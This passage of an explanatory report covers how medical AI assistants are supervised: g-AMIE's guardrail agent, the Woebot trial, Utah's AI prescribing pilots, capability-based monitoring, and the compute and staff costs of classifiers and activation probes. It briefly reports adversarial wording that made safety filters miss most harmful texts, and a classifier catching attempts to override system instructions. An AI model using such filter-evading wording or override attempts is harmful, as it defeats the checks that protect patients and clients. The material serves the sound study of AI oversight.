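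Filters with high sensitivity can also fail when someone tries to fool them. Kang and colleagues took texts that five leading filters had all caught and added wording designed to mislead them. The larger version of Granite Guardian then missed 84% of the texts in finance and 86% in law, while WildGuard missed about 4% in each field.

### Wrong legal and financial advice

The harmful texts in Kang and colleagues' dataset concern misuse, such as money laundering, insider trading and fabricated evidence. A lawyer who innocently asks for cases that support an argument faces a different danger, because the primary model may invent one. An invented case looks much like a real one, so a filter that reads only the text has little evidence that it is fake.

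A citation checker could handle invented cases in the same way that Hakim and colleagues' rule handles invented drug names. It would look up each cited case in a database of court decisions and check any quotation against the original judgment. It would not show whether the case supports the lawyer's argument, and it would need up-to-date records to detect decisions that a higher court had since overturned.

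In finance, a supervisor could check a recommendation against the customer's circumstances, as Khosravi and colleagues' guardrail checks a prescription against a patient's profile. For example, advice to put all of one's savings into shares could suit someone saving for a distant retirement but would be reckless for a customer who needs the money next year for a house deposit. The supervisor could detect the mismatch only if it had the purpose of the savings and the date they were needed.

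Neither the tests of general filters nor error rates from medicine show how often these two checks would work. As in medicine, though, a draft needs to be compared with a reliable outside source, and shared mistakes are a problem. Shared mistakes also appeared in the study of Colombian law described earlier.

Legal work is easier to check than a live conversation with a patient. A lawyer can usually wait several minutes for a citation check before filing a document, and the check can use a database to confirm that a case exists. No database can confirm whether a patient's chest pain is an emergency. Financial advice is harder to label from its results, because a client can lose money on sound advice or profit from reckless advice. A developer would therefore need experts to judge the advice on what the adviser knew at the time.

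## What is left for clinicians to supervise?

Even with an automatic supervisor, clinicians usually still have to approve individual diagnoses and prescriptions, take over cases the supervisor does not clear, and look for errors it missed. They don't always do this well. In a simulated study by Google, physicians' edits to AI-written notes made the diagnoses worse more often than better.

### A guardrail during the chat and a physician afterwards

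The system in that study, g-AMIE, divides the checking between software and a physician. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients and proposes diagnoses, and the "g" stands for "guardrailed". *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how g-AMIE takes the patient's history by text but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician who reviews the case later.

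A dialogue agent questions the patient, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks more questions to narrow it down. A separate guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If the reply contains a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, the guardrail agent rewrites it, with at most three attempts per turn to limit the delay. After the conversation, a third agent writes a clinical note and a draft message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and the next steps.

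The physician sees the transcript, the note and the draft message on one screen and can edit the note and the message. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Suppose the woman with kidney disease asks g-AMIE whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. Like the health-advice detectors described earlier, the guardrail agent should catch both "avoid it" and "take 400 mg". It doesn't have to know which answer is right, so its task is easier than a critic's. But she has to wait for an answer and may take the tablets in the meantime. If she also mentions that she has hardly passed urine since yesterday, waiting could be dangerous, so a clinic that used this design would need a separate route for emergencies.

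### The study of 60 scenarios

Vedadi and colleagues compared g-AMIE with two groups of US clinicians working under the same ban on individual advice. One group had 20 early-career primary-care physicians, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE and once with each group. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians graded the results.

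| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct, according to a model judge | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing physician sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

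Graders found possible advice in 6 of g-AMIE's 60 consultations, but none that they considered definite. One borderline example was a suggestion to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. With so few consultations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. But only one person graded each consultation, and it is hard to decide what counts as advice. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of them.

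The comparison somewhat favours g-AMIE, because physicians normally tell patients what they think is wrong and these clinicians had no training in withholding it. Vedadi and colleagues warn that the results do not show how the two groups perform in ordinary practice. The design also cannot separate the effect of the guardrail agent from that of the dialogue agent, which was also instructed not to give advice.

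Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time that physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. That is a useful saving, but far too small for one physician to oversee hundreds of conversations a day. Reviews of g-AMIE's cases also took slightly longer than reviews of the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. Physicians interviewed later said that reviewing and editing took significant effort.

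### Whether physicians catch errors in polished drafts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. A fluent, complete note could encourage it because nothing about the note's style suggests a mistake. Kellogg and colleagues warn that people who oversee medical AI may miss errors because of automation bias, over-reliance and lost skills.

Across all three groups in the g-AMIE study, the reviewing physicians reported a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they reviewed. They also consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, according to Vedadi and colleagues' qualitative analysis. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

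However, their edits did not reliably improve the advice. Independent graders found that editing improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's notes in only 6.7% of scenarios (4 of 60) and reduced it in 21.7% (13 of 60). Edits improved the early-career physicians' notes in 20% of scenarios. In g-AMIE's treatment plans, the edits tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but made the choice of tests worse.

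The graders considered the reviewing physician's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. In another 43.3%, they thought the physician had not edited the patient's message appropriately, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send it. The physicians had sent 93.3% of the messages, so a clinic that recorded only the approval rate would conclude that nearly all of them were fine.

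Automation bias is only one possible explanation. Good drafts leave less room for improvement, and the reviewers and graders may have disagreed about what a good note contains. The reviewers also had no training in the task and could not contact the patient directly. The study by Vedadi and colleagues still shows that a physician's approval is weak evidence that a draft is right. It cannot show what share of errors a physician would miss, because they did not add known errors to the drafts.

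### Alert fatigue

Clinicians can read far fewer answers if they review only those the supervisor flags. In the clinic example used throughout, the supervisor flags 670 of 10,000 answers. At two minutes each, reviewing the flagged answers takes about 22 hours, compared with 333 hours for reading every answer. However, only 180 of the 670 alarms are correct, and people tend to dismiss alarms after seeing too many false ones, which is known as alert fatigue.

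If tired clinicians dismiss one in five of the correct alarms, 36 unsafe answers reach patients on top of the 20 that the supervisor missed. The combined sensitivity falls from 90% to 72%, and almost three times as many unsafe answers get through. Cutting false alarms can therefore improve safety indirectly, provided that the supervisor does not miss many more unsafe answers as a result.

The share of cases handed to people varies widely between systems. The rule-based sentinel described earlier withheld 78.5% of one weak model's answers in a deliberately difficult test, while Polaris referred 0.77% of live calls to a person. Neither figure measures how carefully people handled the cases they received.

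### Live supervision of real patients

The first AMIE study in a working clinic used much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 adults at a Boston primary-care practice chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. This version was not barred from discussing diagnoses, and it told patients about possible ones to raise with their clinician.

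A physician watched all of each chat over a video call with screen sharing. The physician had to interrupt if anyone was at risk of harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient, if AMIE's part in it could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

None of the 100 chats had to be stopped, so by the rule of three, the true rate of stopped chats could be as high as about 3%. The supervising physicians commented three times. One comment asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two addressed points the conversation had left unclear, so a supervisor that looked only for false statements might have caught only the error about the operation.

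The study excluded people who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental-health complaint, so the risk was lower than in general practice. Live supervision saved no labour, because the supervising physician attended the whole chat and a different clinician then saw the patient. Brodeur and colleagues call their approach conservative. That is reasonable for a first trial, but a clinic could hardly use it for every patient.

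Clinicians can also supervise less intensively. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. The practitioner can edit a reply or take over the conversation. This arrangement lets one person follow several chats, but a patient could act on a bad reply before the practitioner reads it.

Human review can also fail because clinicians don't get to read the material. In the Boston study, they were supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they said they had not had a chance to read them. Research staff had to email the documents because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system. These patients had already heard AMIE's suggestions, whereas g-AMIE's design would have delayed the advice until a clinician read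 the note.

A physician who reads a full transcript may still lack information that is obvious in the room. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) includes a pilot with patient actors in which automatic graders scored how well AMIE and primary-care physicians observed and examined the patient. With text alone, AMIE scored 42.5% and the physicians 26.2%. With video and sound, the scores rose to 70.4% and 55.0%.

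A randomised trial with real patients could show whether such systems improve care. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a trial with the US provider Included Health to compare Google's AI with standard practice. Google has since launched the study.

### Automatic checks alone in the Woebot trial

In a small trial of a mental-health chatbot, people reviewed the replies only after the trial had ended. For *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 160 US adults to use one of two versions of Woebot for two weeks in late 2023. A language model wrote some of the replies in one version (81 people), while the other (79 people) used only scripted rules.

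The generative version checked each message in both directions:

1. A classifier looked for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or others. If it found any, the message never reached the language model, and the app offered a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier caught off-topic messages, including attempts to override the system's instructions, and steered the user back to the exercise.
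3. The prompt told the language model not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.
4. A filter from Microsoft screened the text for hate, sexual violence and self-harm. Woebot's own software then checked the format of the reply and searched it for banned words.

After the trial, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies. They found no diagnoses, medical advice, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions. There were no serious adverse events, and the researchers attributed no adverse events to the app.

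If all the replies were independent, this result would put the true failure rate below about 0.14%. But the replies came from only 81 people, and counting each person as one case raises the limit to 3.7%. The reviewers also worked for Woebot Health, which built the app. Campellone and colleagues did not design the trial to detect statistical differences between the two versions. They also excluded anyone with a suicide attempt in the past year or current suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, so the results provide little evidence about the users for whom a missed warning would be most dangerous.

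The four rules that defined a failure were also narrow. When one user said only that they felt hungover, the app replied that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reviewers marked the reply as undesirable, but it passed because it broke none of the rules. A clinician reading the conversation live might have stepped in, particularly if the user had a drinking problem. The trial had no group that used the language model without the checks, so it cannot show how many bad replies the checks prevented.

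### Withdrawing review in stages

Another approach is to start with full human review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterward, each day. In the third, a physician checks a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

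According to Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, Nolla Health's own announcement differs on several points. It says that two physicians independently approve each of the first prescriptions, a physician reviews all second-stage cases at least weekly, and the final sample is 10% of prescriptions each month. A physician also reviews every case involving a side effect or an escalation. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

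These targets are weaker safeguards than they may appear. If the company tests the AI on 100 prescriptions, a system with a true agreement rate of 90% would still reach 95% about 6% of the time. A system with a true rate of 96%, close to the figure Nolla Health reports from earlier cases, would fail about one time in five. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as 0.6%.

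The agreement rate also depends on how carefully the physicians check. If they see the AI's choice before making their own, automation bias would raise agreement and make it easier for the company to reduce review. In a better test, physicians would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

In the last stage, a random 10% sample can easily miss uncommon errors. If 10 of a month's 1,000 prescriptions were wrong, there would be about a 35% chance that the sample included none of them.

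The strongest protection in this pilot is probably its narrow scope. The AI can select only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne. A mistake is therefore much less likely to cause serious harm than a mistake with a drug such as a blood thinner. The same review schedule would be too lax for riskier drugs.

Utah set longer review periods for an earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

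### Whether the law lets software replace the reviewer

Diagnosis and treatment are regulated activities, and Vedadi and colleagues note that a licensed professional has to remain accountable for them. An automatic supervisor can help that professional decide what to check, but it cannot take over the legal responsibility.

Utah's pilots are temporary exceptions. In *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin explains that state prescribing laws generally assume the prescriber is a licensed person. Utah therefore suspends or adapts particular state rules through agreements with individual companies. The Utah Department of Commerce says such an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

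A state cannot waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises several federal questions. One is whether the software counts as a medical device and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration had to review it before the pilot began. Another is whether software can prescribe the treatment or only a licensed physician can.

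Doctors have also objected. In April 2026, about three months after the Doctronic pilot started, Utah's medical licensing board sent a letter urging the state to suspend it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). Reported incidents in the pilot ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to Hooper Lundy. Those ratings come from comparisons with supervising clinicians' decisions, so they too depend on how well the clinicians checked.

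It is also unclear who is liable for an AI prescriber's mistake. Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI prescriber has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Lower error rates would not settle who may prescribe or who is liable for harm.

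### Monitoring by capability

Once clinicians stop checking every output, a hospital needs another way to notice when a model starts to fail. Hospitals have traditionally monitored each AI tool separately, because developers trained each one for a single task. A hospital may now use the same language model for dozens of tasks. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping those tasks by shared capability, such as summarising, translating or clinical reasoning.

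Their example is a hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three, but too rarely for any one team to see a pattern. By combining the reports, the hospital finds that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It can then shorten the input for all three tasks.

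Pooling tasks makes it easier to tell a real rise in errors from chance. Suppose each of three tasks produces 1,000 documents a month, of which 10 normally have an important omission, and one month each task has 15. Chance alone would produce at least 15 in a single task about 8% of the time, so the team might reasonably ignore the rise if it looked at only one task. The three tasks together have 45 such documents instead of the expected 30, and chance would produce a total at least that high only about 0.6% of the time.

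Pooling can also hide a problem. If omissions doubled from 10 to 20 in the discharge instructions alone, the total would rise by only a third, from 30 to 40. A hospital would need to watch both the combined figures and those for its riskiest tasks. Kellogg and colleagues agree that very high-risk uses, such as recommending treatment without a clinician's review, need their own monitoring.

Kellogg and colleagues recommend two levels of checking. Model judges and other automatic measures screen outputs frequently and cheaply, and people review the cases they flag. People must also periodically check the judges. As with any audit of a supervisor, this check should include outputs the judges passed. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that basic safety guardrails and manual review of simple samples may be enough for smaller organisations.

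Staff also have to correct the faults that monitoring finds. Sometimes they can do this by changing the prompt or updating the documents the model searches, without replacing the model. If the fault lies in how people use the system, they may need a clearer interface or better training. Vendors can change a model without telling the hospital, so Kellogg and colleagues recommend keeping a set of example inputs for every task. Staff can rerun these examples to check whether a suspected fault affects several tasks and whether a correction has worked in all of them.

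## What compute, data and staff does a supervisor require?

Supervisors' computing needs range from a desktop computer to a data centre, but in medicine staff usually cost more than hardware. Clinicians have to label examples, test the supervisor, review its alarms and check it again whenever the primary model or a guideline changes.

### The arithmetic of one check

A language model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NT* operations to process *T* tokens, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule. It leaves out a further cost that grows with the length of the text.

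Suppose the clinic's supervisor reads 2,500 tokens of instructions and patient record and a 500-token draft, then writes a 200-token verdict. Processing these 3,200 tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^14 operations for a supervisor with 70 billion parameters and about 2.6 × 10^13 for one with 4 billion. If a data-centre chip completes 10^14 useful operations a second, which is a cautious assumption, checking 10,000 answers takes 12 hours of chip time with the larger model and 43 minutes with the smaller one.

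A repair takes more compute than a check. For one repair, a 70-billion-parameter primary model reads the record, the draft and the criticism, then writes a new 500-token answer. This takes about 5.2 × 10^14 operations, and the supervisor must then check the new answer. With a supervisor of the same size, supervising an answer that is repaired twice (the most that Wu and colleagues allow their sentinel) takes more than five times as much compute as supervising one that needs no repair.

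Most answers need no repair, so the average computation rises much less. If the clinic's system repairs each of its 670 flagged answers once, supervision with the 70-billion-parameter model takes 14% more computation. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the computation more than doubles, because each repair still uses the large primary model. Repairing the 490 false alarms alone takes slightly more computation than all 10,000 of the smaller model's original checks.

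Running checks in parallel saves time but not computation. Ten specialists that each read the same 3,200 tokens use ten times as many operations as one, although the patient waits only for the slowest. If each specialist is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 10% of turns will be slow (1 − 0.99^10).

The chips also have to hold the model in memory. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 70 GB at 8 bits. The first version of Polaris used 16 bits for the primary model and the model that evaluates drug doses, and 8 bits for most of the others.

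### What developers have used

The reported resources vary widely, as the table shows. MedVAL is the small checker trained on GPT-4o's assessments. The last three rows come from Wu and colleagues' study of the rule-based sentinel.

| System | Size | Training material | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2024 | Over 1 trillion parameters in total | Proprietary medical text and staged calls | Several hundred H100 chips for training |
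| Polaris, 2026 | 300 billion in the primary model, plus over 30 supervisor models | Includes labels from clinicians' test calls | H200 chips for live calls |
| MedVAL | 4 billion | 2,000 inputs, of which 1,131 passed the filter | One A6000 workstation card |
| Fine-tuned primary model | 8 billion | 1,920 examples | Apple M4 Pro |
| Learned critic | Logistic regression | 12,376 records | Any ordinary computer would do |
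| Sentinel | 15 rules | None | Any ordinary computer would do |

Mukherjee and colleagues report that each specialist model in the 2024 version of Polaris had 50 to 100 billion parameters. If the whole trillion-parameter system read 3,200 tokens, it would need about 14 times as many operations as a single 70-billion-parameter supervisor reading the same number. In practice it needs fewer, because many specialists stay inactive until their subject comes up.

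Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a primary model on an M4 Pro, a chip for laptops and small desktop computers, but a supervisor of the same size would need similar hardware. Their critic was trained on about eleven times as many records as MedVAL and still barely distinguished safe outputs from unsafe ones, so dataset size is a poor guide to a supervisor's quality.

Training a small supervisor takes little computation compared with using it. Each training token takes roughly three times as much computation as a token in normal use, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. Aali and colleagues trained for five passes over the data. If each of MedVAL's 1,131 examples had about 1,000 tokens, the training would have taken as much computation as 5,300 checks, or about half a month of the clinic's traffic.

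### Why phone calls leave little time for checking

Long silences make a phone conversation feel unnatural, so Mukherjee and colleagues want Polaris to start speaking within about a second of the patient finishing. Detecting the end of the patient's speech and transcribing it takes 150 to 300 milliseconds, and producing the first sound of the reply takes another 100 to 200. That leaves about 500 milliseconds for the primary model to produce its first token, and the 2026 version takes a median of about 400.

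Large models that reason before they answer are much too slow to check every reply before the patient hears it. In the company's comparison, leading 2025 models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 2 and 22 seconds to begin an answer. A supervisor built on such a model could still review a call afterwards or run in the background.

A supervisor has to wait for the primary model to finish its draft. If the primary model writes 40 tokens at 30 milliseconds each, the check cannot finish until at least 1.2 seconds after the model starts writing. This is probably one reason Polaris's specialists mostly give the primary model instructions before it writes. Written explanations also add delay. At the same speed, a supervisor that returns one word instead of a 200-token verdict saves about six seconds, and it can write its reasons later.

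Mukherjee and colleagues made the primary model faster by removing layers from a 405-billion-parameter model and then training the remaining 300 billion parameters further. The smaller model handled 31% more requests per second. At the slow end (the 99th percentile), the time per token fell from 267 to 118 milliseconds.

The system also saves time by caching the context. On the first turn of a call, the primary model processes about 2,450 tokens of instructions and background, which takes an estimated 450 milliseconds. The system keeps the intermediate results in memory and sends each later turn to the same machine, so the model has only about 128 new tokens to process, which takes an estimated 25 milliseconds. In a 60-turn call with these averages, the model would process about 10,000 tokens instead of 374,000.

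A supervisor built on a different model cannot reuse the primary model's cache. If it follows the whole call, it needs its own cache, which takes more memory.

A supervisor has more time in written services. A patient who types a question can wait a few seconds, and a supervisor that checks notes overnight can take several minutes over each one.

### Sending only doubtful cases to an expensive check

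A system can save computation by screening everything with a check that uses little of it and sending only the doubtful cases to a check that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which the first layer quickly rejected most candidates with little computation.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the average cost as

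*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ is the cost of the expensive one and *f* is the share of cases that reach it. If the 4-billion-parameter supervisor screens every answer and passes 10% to the 70-billion-parameter one, *C* is about 7 × 10^13 operations. That is 16% of the cost of using the larger model for everything.

Running a computationally demanding check only on answers flagged by a lighter one saves computation but can reduce sensitivity, because unsafe answers that the first check clears never reach the second. If the first check forwards 95% of unsafe answers and the second catches 90% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. Developers therefore set the first check's cut-off low, so that it forwards nearly all unsafe answers along with many safe ones. The extra safe answers require more computation, but they take up clinicians' time only if the second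 check flags them too.

The best figures on compute come from Anthropic's filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these filters increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The filters also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, though this increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

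Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later built a two-stage version in which the first model was about a third of the size of the second. This version used 28% as much compute as the original filters. Only about 10% of traffic reached the second model, so the first accounted for about 77% of that compute. To make much larger savings, the researchers needed a first check that used less compute.

### Reading the primary model's activations

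The cheaper check they chose was a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the primary model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*).

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the primary model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model.

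In Anthropic's 2026 system, a probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system uses 3.5% as much compute as the original filters, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts its overhead at roughly 1% of the primary model's compute. In a month-long test on live traffic with blocking turned off, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, which means the classifier cleared about 99% of the exchanges the probe sent it.

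These filters are designed to detect attempted misuse rather than medical mistakes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested a method closer to a clinic's needs. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the tests included medical records and dialogues between doctors and patients.

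At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. The probe used about a millionth of the compute of the monitors it roughly matched in overall performance. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor checked only the 40% of cases the probe was least certain about, the two together did as well as that monitor did when it checked every case.

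A probe of this kind would not detect that the ibuprofen advice is wrong for the woman with kidney disease. At best, it would flag the conversation as high-stakes and send both good and bad replies to a supervisor that uses more compute. Its classification can also depend on a single word. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

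A hospital can use a probe only if it has access to the primary model's activations, which companies that rent out models do not usually provide. A probe also works only with the model it was built for, so a hospital that changes its primary model needs a new probe.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that, on attempts to misuse the primary model, a probe's scores differed more from those of a separate classifier than two separate classifiers' scores differed from each other. This suggests that a probe may not share the primary model's blind spots, even though it relies on the same internal calculations. Whether the finding also holds for medical errors is unknown.

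A developer with access to the model can also retrain only its last layer as a classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that this slightly outperformed a separate classifier that would have added about 25% to the compute needed to run the model. In their illustrative estimate, the retrained layer adds about 4%.

### Labelling, testing and upkeep

If grading one output takes five minutes, physicians would need 70 hours to grade the 840 outputs in MedVAL's test, plus extra time for the 90 that several of them graded. A much smaller review can still be worthwhile. The review of Wu and colleagues' sentinel covered 50 cases, which one physician could judge in an afternoon at the same pace.

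Testing a voice system takes far more labour. Mukherjee and colleagues report that more than 7,000 clinicians have made over 500,000 test calls to Polaris, or about 70 calls each. If each call took ten minutes and a clinician cost $60 an hour, the calls took about 83,000 hours and cost $5 million. According to the 2024 paper, calls often last more than 20 minutes. At that length, both figures would at least double. Neither estimate includes reviewing the concerns that clinicians raised.

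Privacy law adds work before training can begin. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, generally requires a hospital to have a contract with any company that handles identifiable patient records for it. Developers can instead remove identifying details, but these include most dates, and a supervisor may need dates to calculate how old a kidney test is. European Union law sets stricter conditions for health data than for most other personal data. A hospital that runs a small supervisor on its own computers avoids sending records to another company.

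Access to data can also determine what a supervisor is trained on. Aali and colleagues tested MedVAL on radiology reports from a hospital database that is only partly open, so they trained it on a related task that used openly available chest X-ray reports.

When a drug's maximum dose changes, a pharmacist might correct a reference table in an hour. Retraining and retesting a supervisor that learned the old limit from examples would take far longer. Mukherjee and colleagues designed Polaris so that staff can update one specialist model at a time as drugs and policies change, without retraining the whole system.

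Changing the primary model also creates work for clinicians. The hospital can reuse its test questions, but clinicians have to grade the new model's answers.

### Budgets for a research team and a hospital

All the prices, salaries and working times below are assumptions. A rented chip costs $3 an hour.

A small research team wants to train a 4-billion-parameter supervisor for one task and test it on 800 answers. Two physicians each spend five minutes labeling every answer, and a third spends five minutes settling each of 120 disagreements. The labeling takes 143 hours and costs $21,500 at $150 an hour. The team spends $600 on 200 hours of chip time, which allows for failed runs, and $100 on a commercial model that writes the training examples. Two researchers work on the project for six months, at a combined cost of $150,000.

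The total is about $172,000, and computing accounts for less than 1% of it. If half the test answers are unsafe and the supervisor catches 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval for that catch rate runs from about 87% to 93%. This estimate is precise enough to compare designs, but not to predict how the supervisor would perform in a clinic.

The hospital installs an existing supervisor of the same size for the clinic's assistant, which writes 10,000 answers a month. Clinicians cost $100 an hour and take two minutes to review an answer, or five minutes to grade one in a formal test.

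| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Two running day and night, one of them a spare | $53,000 |
| Reviewing alarms | 670 a month | $27,000 |
| Auditing answers that passed | 500 a month | $20,000 |
| Retesting | 300 answers four times a year, two clinicians each | $20,000 |
| Engineer | Half-time | $90,000 |
| Clinical lead | One day a week | $40,000 |
| Privacy and security review | Fixed sum | $15,000 |
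| **Total** | | **$265,000** |

This comes to about $2.20 per answer. The hospital pays for the chips mainly to have them always available, since the checks take less than an hour a month.

At 100,000 answers a month, ten times as many, reviewing alarms would cost about $268,000 a year and the other costs would barely change. The total would be about $506,000, or 42 cents per answer. Halving the false alarm rate from 5% to 2.5% would save about $98,000 a year in clinicians' time. A 70-billion-parameter supervisor that achieved this would be worth using even if it needed twice as many chips, at an extra cost of $53,000. At 10,000 answers a month, the same improvement would save less than $10,000, so the hospital should keep the smaller supervisor unless the larger one also catches more unsafe answers.

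The table's estimates hold only if clinicians already on duty have time to review the alarms. If the hospital wants someone free to respond within minutes at any hour, it has to pay for 8,760 hours of cover a year, which would cost $876,000. Staff would spend about 270 of those hours reviewing alarms.
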